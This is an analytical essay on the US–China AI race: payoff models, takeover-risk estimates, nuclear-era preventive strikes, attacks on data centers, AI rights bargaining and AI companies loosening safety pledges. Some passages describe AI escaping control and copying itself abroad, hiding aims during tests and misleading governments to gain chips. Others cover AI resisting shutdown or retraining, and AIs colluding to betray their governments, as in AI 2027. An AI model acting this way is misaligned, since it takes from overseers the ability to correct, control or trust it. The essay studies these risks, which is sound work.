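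Loss of control is one of three dangers that a country would have to survive to win. It would first have to avoid a war. Rivals will keep pace if spies can steal the work of its AI project, and otherwise they have a reason to attack. Even if the AI obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory meant to protect democracy could end it.

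Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a government should hold back even if it thinks its rival is only 12% likely to do the same.

The example is too optimistic because it makes holding back alone almost harmless. A country that did so would have a payoff only 1 lower than in a mutual race, even though its rival would supposedly go on to dominate the world. If that outcome were worth −10 instead of 0, the government would need to be about 58% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

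Another of their examples shows why some governments would race anyway. In this one, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so building looks safer, and China may be making the same calculation.

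A government that believes nobody can control superintelligence has no reason to race to build it, but may still have a reason to attack a rival that does. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries enforcing a ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman hope that shared fear of such a conflict would make enforcement unnecessary. But a government that shared this fear would be especially alarmed if a less worried rival kept building.

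### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and even a president could not stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him calling the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

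In an interview the following week, Patel asked Paul Christiano about the next year alone (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano put the risk of takeover closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence at about one in three unless developers slowed down. These are one expert's judgments, which nobody can check against past cases. Christiano is also much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, so his estimates leave more room for a government to hope that it could win.

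Christiano's advice nevertheless goes against racing. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying they should stop "right now". A company might realize halfway through an intelligence explosion that it was losing control of its AI. If China had already stolen the model, the company would find it very hard to stop, because China could carry on.

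### What a warhead cannot do

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance. Other physicists calculated before the first test that the atmosphere would not ignite. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, partly because its behavior would depend on its aims as well as on physics.

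A missile goes where its crew aims it, so the victim can usually hold a government responsible. An AI running a cyber campaign may choose its own targets, as OpenAI's escaped agents did. Deterrence works by frightening whoever decides to attack, so a threat against Washington can't prevent an attack that nobody there ordered. If the victim retaliated anyway, two governments that both wanted peace could end up at war.

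Unlike a warhead, an AI model can be copied while the original stays with its owner. If an AI could copy itself onto computers abroad, destroying its original data center would no longer disable it. Missile submarines, which could similarly survive a first strike, made both governments safer in the Cold War, but an AI that could survive this way would be safe from both governments. Rivals threatening sabotage under MAIM would have to act before the AI spread, which gives them another reason to attack early. However, the largest models need so many chips that there might be few places where they could run undetected.

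Unlike a warhead, an AI could also offer a losing government new weapons, or help an ambitious general plan a coup, in return for chips and less supervision. Even if a country had frightened its rival into holding back, an AI might change the rival's mind with a better offer. But people could also bargain with such an AI, and perhaps persuade it not to fight them by offering it something in return.

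An AI that can refuse orders could strengthen or weaken deterrence. China would have less reason to strike early if it expected an American AI to refuse to start a war, but less to fear from striking first if it expected the AI to refuse to retaliate. The safest AI would refuse only orders to start a war, and China would have to be sure that it would make that distinction under pressure.

An AI with hidden aims might behave well only during tests, so a government could be relying on a weapon that would turn against it. Warheads don't pose this problem, because engineers can take them apart, and a faulty one doesn't work any better while they are watching. Governments would probably also use AI to estimate their rivals' progress, and an AI that wanted more chips could exaggerate how far ahead the other side was. Each side was often wrong about the other under MAD too, but not because its own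 weapons were deceiving it.

Nuclear deterrence requires everyone who could start a war to expect to lose from it. But a misaligned AI might gain from a war that crippled the people able to shut it down. A full nuclear exchange would serve it poorly, because it would still need power stations, chip factories and people to run them. It might gain more from a tense peace in which each government, fearing the other, gave its own AI more chips and less supervision.

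Threatening the AI in return would be difficult. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that the AI may have no cities or civilians to hold hostage. Its data centers may be in human cities, so bombing them would kill people.

### The first-strike problem between people and AI

People and AI could have reasons to fear a first strike from each other. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an AI that is somewhat misaligned and about as powerful as humanity, so that either side might win a fight. The company that owns the AI will want to shut it down or retrain it, because a better-aligned replacement would be more profitable. An AI that can plan will expect this and have a reason to prevent it. Each side also has a reason to defeat the other permanently, since a half-defeated enemy could strike back.

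In the model, an attack by people includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals, and an attack by the AI is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each side does better by attacking whatever the other does (5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 rather than 0 if it attacks). Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

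Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest giving the AI something to lose. A right not to be deleted is the obvious place to start, but it might not be enough. Suppose the law makes people treat an obedient AI better, so that exploiting it gives them 3,500 and leaves it with 1,500. The AI then gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get from a fight. But if the gain from a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, people can't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. People would also be tempted to take the right away later, since honoring it costs them money.

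One proposal is to give AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and both sides would gain. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack. Neither side would then want to destroy the other.

They leave out the possibility that trade will end, and say that giving less weight to later trades would only increase the number required. But it's possible that no number would be enough. If each trade has more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected total never reaches 5,000. If each trade were worth 300, that limit would rise to 6%. So the plan depends on both sides expecting to trade profitably for a long time.

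Even then, peace requires trust, because the new game is a coordination game in which a side that trades while the other attacks still gets nothing. Each side must be more than 50% sure that the other will trade if the future trade is worth 6,000 to each, but 10% is enough if it is worth 14,000. Salib and Goldstein think granting the AI legal rights would help by showing it that people intended to keep trading.

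### Objections to AI rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could gain from trading with people even if it did everything better than they do, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. In the same way, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power for something more valuable.

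This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. The paper acknowledges that an AI short of energy might seize the power supply and let people starve.

Rights would also let a misaligned AI grow rich and buy influence or weapons. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* favors giving AIs more autonomy but concedes that giving it to AIs that show signs of misalignment appears risky. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, unlimited copying and self-improvement, and could make the other rights conditional on the AI not becoming more able to harm people. These limits make the plan safer but leave the AI with more to gain by breaking it.

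Another objection is that a court can't restrain an AI strong enough to overthrow the government. The authors agree that no court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since there might be nobody left to sue. They answer that courts could enforce the small trades, and that laws would still guide the companies, judges and police who deal with the AI. They accept that none of this would matter to an AI that could win while losing almost nothing. In a footnote, they suggest making the AI lose more by using something like Russia's Dead Hand, a system built to launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. This version would destroy resources the AI valued if it took over, but a clever AI would presumably disable it first.

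The race makes rights harder to grant. A company that compensated its AIs with computing time would have less of it for research than a rival that didn't, so each might wait for the other to go first. If Christiano is right about the speed of progress, there might be only a few months when AI is strong enough to bargain but too weak to win.

### Why bargaining with AI could fail

Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining theory to people and AI. If each has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, both should prefer any settlement that gives each side more than 40%. (The paper misprints the formula for one end of this range, but that doesn't affect the argument.)

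Agreement becomes impossible if the two sides are too optimistic about their chances of winning. If the AI thinks it has an 80% chance, it will demand at least 64% of what is at stake. If people think they have a 60% chance, they will demand at least 48%, and the two demands add up to 112%. Countries can judge each other by past wars and the size of their armies, but nobody has fought a war against AI, and test scores don't show who would win one. People might not see that they need to bargain if they think of AI as a tool.

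Shifts in power also create the commitment problem that Fearon described. AI is likely to grow stronger, so people can't rely on it to accept tomorrow what it accepts today. Some compromises would themselves shift power. If an AI agreed to keep an off switch, people would have the means to win the next dispute. The AI would gain that advantage if people let it improve itself.

If fighting began, it could be unusually hard to limit. Countries often settle on obvious limits without discussing them, such as a river or a ban on poison gas. Schelling called these focal points. They work best when both sides have something similar to lose, as when two countries spare each other's cities. Goldstein suggests creating such similarities between humans and AIs, perhaps by giving AIs territory in Antarctica or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of AI computers. Both ideas would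 require people to accept AIs as a party to negotiations, which few governments seem ready to do.

### Deals between AIs

AIs might find it easier to make peace with each other than with people. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes how this could happen. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each come to depend on a misaligned superintelligence while they build up their armies. The AIs then help negotiate a peace treaty. Both governments agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to enforce the treaty. But the two AIs secretly design it to serve their own aims, and it later kills almost everyone. In the other ending, only the Chinese AI is misaligned, and it betrays its government in return for a share of the resources in space.

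The first deal makes sense in Goldstein's model. If each AI had an even chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of the prize, it could expect 40% by fighting and 50% by splitting the prize with the other AI. Neither would need to leave anything for the government it worked for.

The AIs would still have to trust each other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code. A program can cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against everything else, so no other program can exploit it. Modern AIs are much harder to read, but they might exchange copies of themselves for testing or, as in *AI 2027*, build a successor together, with each checking the other's work.

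The AIs might not need a deal if they had the same aims. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of an AI could act as a single decision-maker if their goals were identical and they could coordinate. If China stole the best American model and put it to work, as Christiano fears, the same AI might advise both governments.

AIs with different aims would face many of the same difficulties in cooperating as people do. Each might exaggerate its strength or expect the other to break the deal once it had grown more powerful. Goldstein suggests making cooperation even harder by building AIs that think in very different ways. He borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of 20 if its members can't agree to rush him together. Rival laboratories that kept their methods secret might produce some of this variety by accident.

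The abilities that could let AIs conspire could also help governments keep their promises. In the earlier two-period example, the declining country attacked because nobody could make its rival hand over 0.6 of the second prize. An AI that both countries trusted, and that controlled the prize, could hand over that share when it was due. AI could also make inspections less intrusive. It could read a laboratory's secret records, report only whether the laboratory had broken the agreement, and then be erased.

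For this to work, both governments would have to know what the AI was trying to do, and the difficulty of knowing that is what makes superintelligence dangerous. The country with better engineers might also hide a back door in a jointly built system. An AI inspector is easier to trust than an AI enforcer because it needs much less power. Each country could supply its own inspector, a model too weak to threaten anyone, and people would need to investigate only when the two reports disagreed.

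## Whether rivals would attack, and whether an attack would work

As far as anyone knows, no government has attacked a rival's AI project to hold it back, so the best guide to whether a government would do so, and what it would gain, is how governments have treated rivals' nuclear programs. American officials considered attacking the Soviet Union, and later China, to keep them from becoming stronger nuclear powers, but the United States attacked neither. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear programs in Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

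### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the monopoly would end. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in those years, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. Interest continued after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The historian Marc Trachtenberg traced that interest through the upper levels of government until 1954 in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988). A roundtable on his work from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, highlights his argument that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had thought.

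The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy, and he was prepared for war if it refused. He later denied this, then admitted it in a 1959 television interview. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought war was coming anyway and favored attacking early. After his death, *Life* magazine reported that he used to ask why the United States should bomb tomorrow rather than today. The Soviet Union could have avoided war under Russell's proposal by agreeing to inspections, but not under von Neumann's.

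The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. *A Report to the President Pursuant to the President's Directive* (1950), the policy paper better known as NSC-68, accepted that an atomic attack would do great damage but estimated that it would not make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun most of Europe and Asia. The paper also warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Defense Department's files, gives this moral objection more weight, calling it probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its atomic monopoly. The moral and military reasons are hard to separate, because people more readily condemn a war they do not expect to win.

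By 1953 the United States had far more bombs, and President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether the country's duty to future generations might require it to start a war at the best moment. The following year he asked his officers what they would do with a ruined Soviet Union after beating it. His administration's next statement of basic security policy formally rejected preventive war.

Poor intelligence would have made an American strike difficult to time in any case. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably get its first bomb in mid-1953.

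### China's first bomb

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. According to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), he mused about sending an anonymous airplane to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. Officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed commando raids with the government of Taiwan. In 1963 they also asked the Soviet Union to help, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused.

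They did all this before anyone had carefully studied what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the question in 1963 and concluded that a bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China while Chinese forces could not reach the United States. His superior, Walt Rostow, added that China might become more cautious, since it would not want to lose its few weapons.

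In April 1964 Johnson examined four ways to attack China's plants. American bombers would have needed too many flights to destroy them completely. The United States had no agents in China who could attack them on the ground, and Taiwan's air force was too weak. A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could have badly damaged one plant, but several had to be attacked at almost the same time. Even a fully successful attack would have gained the United States perhaps four or five years. China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defenses, and might have retaliated against Taiwan or American bases.

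Johnson also warned that the United States might not know where all the targets were. He was right, and his own study misjudged one of them. American analysts expected China to use plutonium and paid most attention to a supposed reactor at Baotou. Johnson thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. But it had already been producing bomb-grade uranium for about three months, and that uranium went into China's first bomb.

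President Johnson's advisers met on September 15, 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test. They tentatively decided against an unprovoked American attack but left open joint action with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. The National Security Archive notes that the advisers' record of the meeting leaves unclear whether Secretary of State Dean Rusk ever seriously discussed joint action with the Soviet ambassador. Johnson was weeks away from an election and did not want a confrontation with China.

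Some officials thought the studies by Robert Johnson, the planner, were complacent. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes a Pentagon report from October 1964 which warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued that Johnson had given too little weight to the chance that an attack would discourage other countries from building bombs. Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, believed he was China's main target, and after the test he kept demanding an attack.

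China did not become the aggressor Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. But the decision not to attack depended on the judgment that the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb. A president who believed that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage could accept everything else in Johnson's study and still order an attack. A delay of four or five years would also be very long in the AI race.

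### Osirak and Iran

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, uses Iraqi sources to show that the raid changed Iraq's intentions. The reactor was poorly suited to making bombs, and Iraq had not yet committed to a weapons program. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret one based on enriching uranium. He released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it, and by a widely cited account its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000.

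Defenders of the raid can answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But ending the program that followed the raid took the Gulf War and years of intrusive inspections.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 and killed more than a dozen of its scientists. American bombers then dropped 14 of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. In an early assessment, American intelligence estimated that the attacks had delayed the program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

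The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. The nuclear program was one of their reasons, and they would have had less cause to attack again if the first attack had ended it. An attacker that only delays a program must watch for its revival, often with worse information than before the attack.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It excludes targets that already had nuclear weapons. The paper compares these cases statistically with pairs of countries in which nobody considered an attack. Governments were more likely to attack or plan to if they had fought the other country before, if its regime was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies.

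The United States and China meet all three conditions today. They also met them in 1964, when the United States planned an attack but did not carry it out, so the conditions may predict plans better than attacks. Most attacks took place during wars that had already begun. Allied forces raided the plant in Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors during the Iran-Iraq War, and the United States bombed Iraq's facilities in the Gulf War. If the same pattern holds for AI, data centers are more likely to be attacked during a war over Taiwan than in peacetime.

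A Chinese or American AI project would also belong to a country with nuclear weapons, a kind of target Fuhrmann and Kreps left out. The nearest precedent is from 1969, when the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear forces during border fighting, five years after China's first nuclear test. It did not attack, and historians still disagree about whether it meant the threat.

### What would tempt a government to attack an AI project

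Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions under which a government might attack to stop a rival from gaining an advantage in AI. Their framework has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether the government thinks that conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival will make extreme demands without fighting. Applied to the older cases and to AI, the framework gives roughly this picture:

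| Variable | United States and China, 1964 | Israel and Iran, 2025 | United States and China, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Small, in the State Department's view | A threat to Israel's survival, in its leaders' view | Anywhere from small to decisive |
| Effect of an attack | A delay of four or five years | A delay of months to two years | Perhaps a delay of months |
| Cost of an attack | Retaliation against Taiwan or American bases | Missile attacks, but no nuclear retaliation | Possible nuclear war after bombing, much less after covert sabotage |
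| Is conflict inevitable? | Most officials doubted it | It had already begun | Disputed |

The first variable matters most for AI because estimates of it differ widely. Burdette and Demelash find that leaders are most tempted to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect those changes to come fast and the first country to keep its lead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would weaken that temptation.

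In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concludes that the leaders most likely to attack are those who are convinced of how powerful AI may become. This is uncomfortable because he thinks most people would say that governments should understand AI's potential power.

Exercises give this some support. RAND's Two Moonshots exercise was about how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says that in Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, governments that believed they were losing sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying its AI. Players do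 not have to live with the consequences of a war, so these results are better evidence of what people find tempting than of what governments would do.

Leaders may also be unsure what AGI would do. Another RAND paper on preventive action, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, argues that this uncertainty could make an attack more or less likely. A government might imagine the worst and attack, or decide not to risk a war over a danger whose size and timing nobody knows. American officials did some of both in the early 1960s, and became calmer after Robert Johnson studied the danger in detail. A similar study of AI might alarm officials instead, if it found that the danger was real.

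Covert sabotage would probably be much less risky for the attacker than bombing, because the victim might mistake it for a bug. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might gamble if they thought AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and that they could prevent this without a general war. If sabotage looks low-risk and deniable, leaders can more easily believe they would avoid such a war, even if they are wrong.

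As von Neumann's argument shows, a government that is sure it will eventually have to fight has only to decide when it would have the best chance of winning. American officials who call China a "supervillain" make people in both countries more likely to believe that war is inevitable, because Chinese officials can also read the speeches.

Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and judge the absolute probability of war to be low. They also find that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

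There are good reasons for the second conclusion, even though most writers worry about the country that is behind. Before AGI exists, the trailing government would have to risk a war based on a forecast. Once one country has AGI, its leaders can see what it does and what they would lose by sharing it. They might also use it to find weaknesses in the rival's computers, which would make an attack easier. The United States let its nuclear monopoly end in the 1940s, but it had no easy way to stop the Soviet program. An American government with AGI might think it could stop a rival's program easily.

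### What an attack could destroy

Stopping China or the United States from developing advanced AI would require hitting hundreds of targets in its homeland, and Mazarr argues that neither country could do this to the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the smaller aim of wrecking one training run, which might take only one attack on one site. Both views can be right, since interrupting a project is much easier than ending it.

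How much an interruption slows research depends on how much that research relies on computing power. Parrack estimated that 3.5 times as much computing power might make a laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds as a laboratory loses chips, losing 70% of them would still leave its research running at about 54% of its original speed. An attacker would have to destroy about 99% of the chips to cut research to a tenth of its original speed. The relationship might well stop holding before that point, because the largest training runs need many chips working together.

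A delay could still decide a close race. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when an attack cuts its speed to 54%. It then loses almost half a month of its lead for every month the damage lasts, so the lead disappears after about six and a half months. If it rebuilds in four months, it will still be ahead. The company xAI said it built its first large data center, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days in 2024. A laboratory with spare chips might recover about as fast, but one waiting for new chips or large electrical transformers could take much longer. American export controls would make replacing chips particularly hard for China.

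The victim could also sabotage the attacker's laboratories in return, as in Root's model, and this might slow the race without improving anyone's position.

Finished models are harder to destroy than data centers. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and the model survives the bombing of a data center if there is a copy elsewhere. Even an unfinished training run can survive, because developers regularly save its state and can restart from the last save on other machines. But the laboratory would still need many chips to serve millions of users or train a successor, so an attack could slow its future progress.

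The staff would also survive most attacks and remember what they had learned. Iraq lost its reactor in 1981 but kept its physicists, who then built a larger program. Israel killed scientists in Iran to avoid that outcome. If a rival killed employees of a company in Beijing or San Francisco, their government would see it as the start of a war.

Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend building data centers that are dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that no single site is essential. But chips in distant buildings exchange data more slowly than chips in one building. A company in a close race might not accept that slowdown to protect itself against an attack it considers unlikely.

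Attackers have also found cheaper ways to reach distant targets. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to damage strategic bombers thousands of kilometers from the front. A similar attack could disable a data center without foreign aircraft crossing the border, because its transformers and cooling equipment stand in the open. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence about how China or the United States would respond in peacetime.

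### Data centers as targets

In March 2026, during the war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Most attackers in the nuclear cases also struck during a war that had already begun. The bombings show that a government may treat a company's data centers as military targets even when the company is based in another country.

The Gulf attacks are weaker evidence about whether bombing could stop an AI project, because they hit commercial cloud facilities, which rent computing power to many customers. Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three zones, placed far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one. An enemy can defeat part of that protection by bombing more than one zone, but customers who keep copies of their data in another region can move their work there. A laboratory can move its saved models just as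 easily, but it cannot continue a large training run until it finds another building with enough connected chips.

When a cloud facility is damaged, a customer with a backup can regain service within hours, but the company that has to repair the building can need months. The repair time matters more for the AI race, and Amazon's records of how long it took to replace damaged chips and restore power would help other companies estimate how long an attack might delay them.

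A laboratory could test how much a strike would set it back by disconnecting its largest data center for a week. It would measure how much research continued and how long its engineers took to resume training elsewhere. If work carried on almost normally, a rival would have little to gain from a single strike. Publishing that result might deter an attack, but a laboratory that did badly would have reason to keep the result secret.

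Governments could test their ability to time an attack without attacking anyone. Every few months, an intelligence agency could write down when it expects a rival laboratory to reach a particular level of capability, then compare each forecast with what happened. In 1949 the CIA's best estimate for the Soviet bomb was off by almost four years. An agency whose forecasts were off by even six months could not reliably time an attack in a race where the leader is three months ahead.

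## Whether racing has weakened safety at AI companies

The formal models predict that companies in a close race will give up safety to keep pace with their rivals. The leading companies' actions in 2025 and 2026 partly fit that prediction. They shortened tests and loosened promises, but they also paused training and held back a new model. Competition is seldom the only plausible reason for either the cutbacks or the restraint.

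### Shorter testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had also become less thorough, and that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter.

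The timing fits the race models, because OpenAI had far more serious competitors in 2025 than when it was testing GPT-4. But testing methods had changed too. Under the framework OpenAI published that month, every new frontier model goes through automated tests, and slower studies by human experts follow only if the company's safety advisers want more evidence. Automated tests can take days, while the older kind took months.

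Miles Brundage considers this explanation in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He finds from companies' own reports that outside testers get between a few days and a few weeks to test a model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He accepts that better methods account for part of the change, but argues that if they accounted for all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems.

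Those examples are weaker evidence than they seem that racing has harmed safety. Nobody has counted how many faults the longer tests of 2023 missed, so the share of faults that testing misses may not have risen. Developers also don't know how to reliably stop a model from cheating, and a few more months of testing might not have taught them how.

Brundage's other example is security. RAND researchers judged that the leading companies were years away from being able to stop a capable state from stealing their models, although the companies expected to have extremely powerful systems within months or years. This shows that the companies accepted a large risk, but not that they lowered a standard they once met. Competition probably still matters, since a company with no rivals could wait for its security to catch up.

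### Promises with a way out

On April 15, 2025, four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published a new version of its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Brundage notes that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies at the time also allowed them to relax safeguards if others did.

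The clause is evidence of what OpenAI expected from its competitors, not that it has weakened its own safeguards. Its reasoning is sound for some dangers, since a criminal who can already use a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second one. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape control, and two uncontrolled models are more dangerous than one. So if OpenAI strictly applied its condition about overall risk, it could seldom use the clause to relax its precautions against misaligned AI.

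Anthropic also promised in the original version of its policy, from September 2023, to halt development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic later described this commitment as independent of what other developers did, but by May 2025 the policy contained the exception that Brundage mentions. Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026.

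Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced the earlier policy, cites a "collective action problem". It says that if one careful company paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet. So Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, before the promise had forced it to stop.

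In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives reasons besides competition. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The US government had also turned against regulation, and the highest levels of the old policy might have required safeguards that no company could build alone. For example, RAND describes its strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

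These other reasons explain why Anthropic rewrote its thresholds, but they don't fully explain why it dropped its promise to pause. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. Competition better explains the change, because rivals might not join a pause. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A pause would also have cost Anthropic revenue, which it might have wanted to avoid even without rivals.

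In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that attributing the change in Anthropic's policy to competitive pressure alone leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". He writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change as it learned more.

An earlier revision is harder to interpret. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the standard for the first time. It explained the change by saying that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. That may be correct, but a company in a hurry to release a model would also have had reason to reach that conclusion in May.

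In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The statement shows how much trust Anthropic lost through the decision, but the signers were judging conduct that was already public, so it should not count as separate evidence that safety has declined.

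### Why unconditional promises fail first

A conditional pledge binds a company only as long as its rivals meet some standard, while an unconditional pledge binds it whatever they do. The RAND model of two countries choosing how fast to develop AI shows why a company under pressure would abandon an unconditional pledge first. Both kinds of pledge require the same restraint if the rival holds back. If the rival accelerates, a company with a conditional pledge can accelerate too, but one with an unconditional pledge has to stay slow, which lowers its payoff by 1.6 in both versions of the game. If the rival has an even chance of accelerating, the company's average payoff is therefore 0.8 lower under the unconditional pledge.

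In the prisoner's dilemma version, an unconditional pledge doesn't influence the rival, which does better by accelerating in any case. In the coordination game, an unconditional pledge is more useful than a conditional one. A rival that is certain of the other's restraint prefers to hold back as well (a payoff of 6 against 4.6), whereas two companies with conditional pledges may each wait for the other to hold back first. Competition therefore destroys unconditional pledges soonest, even though they may be the kind that could have ended the race.

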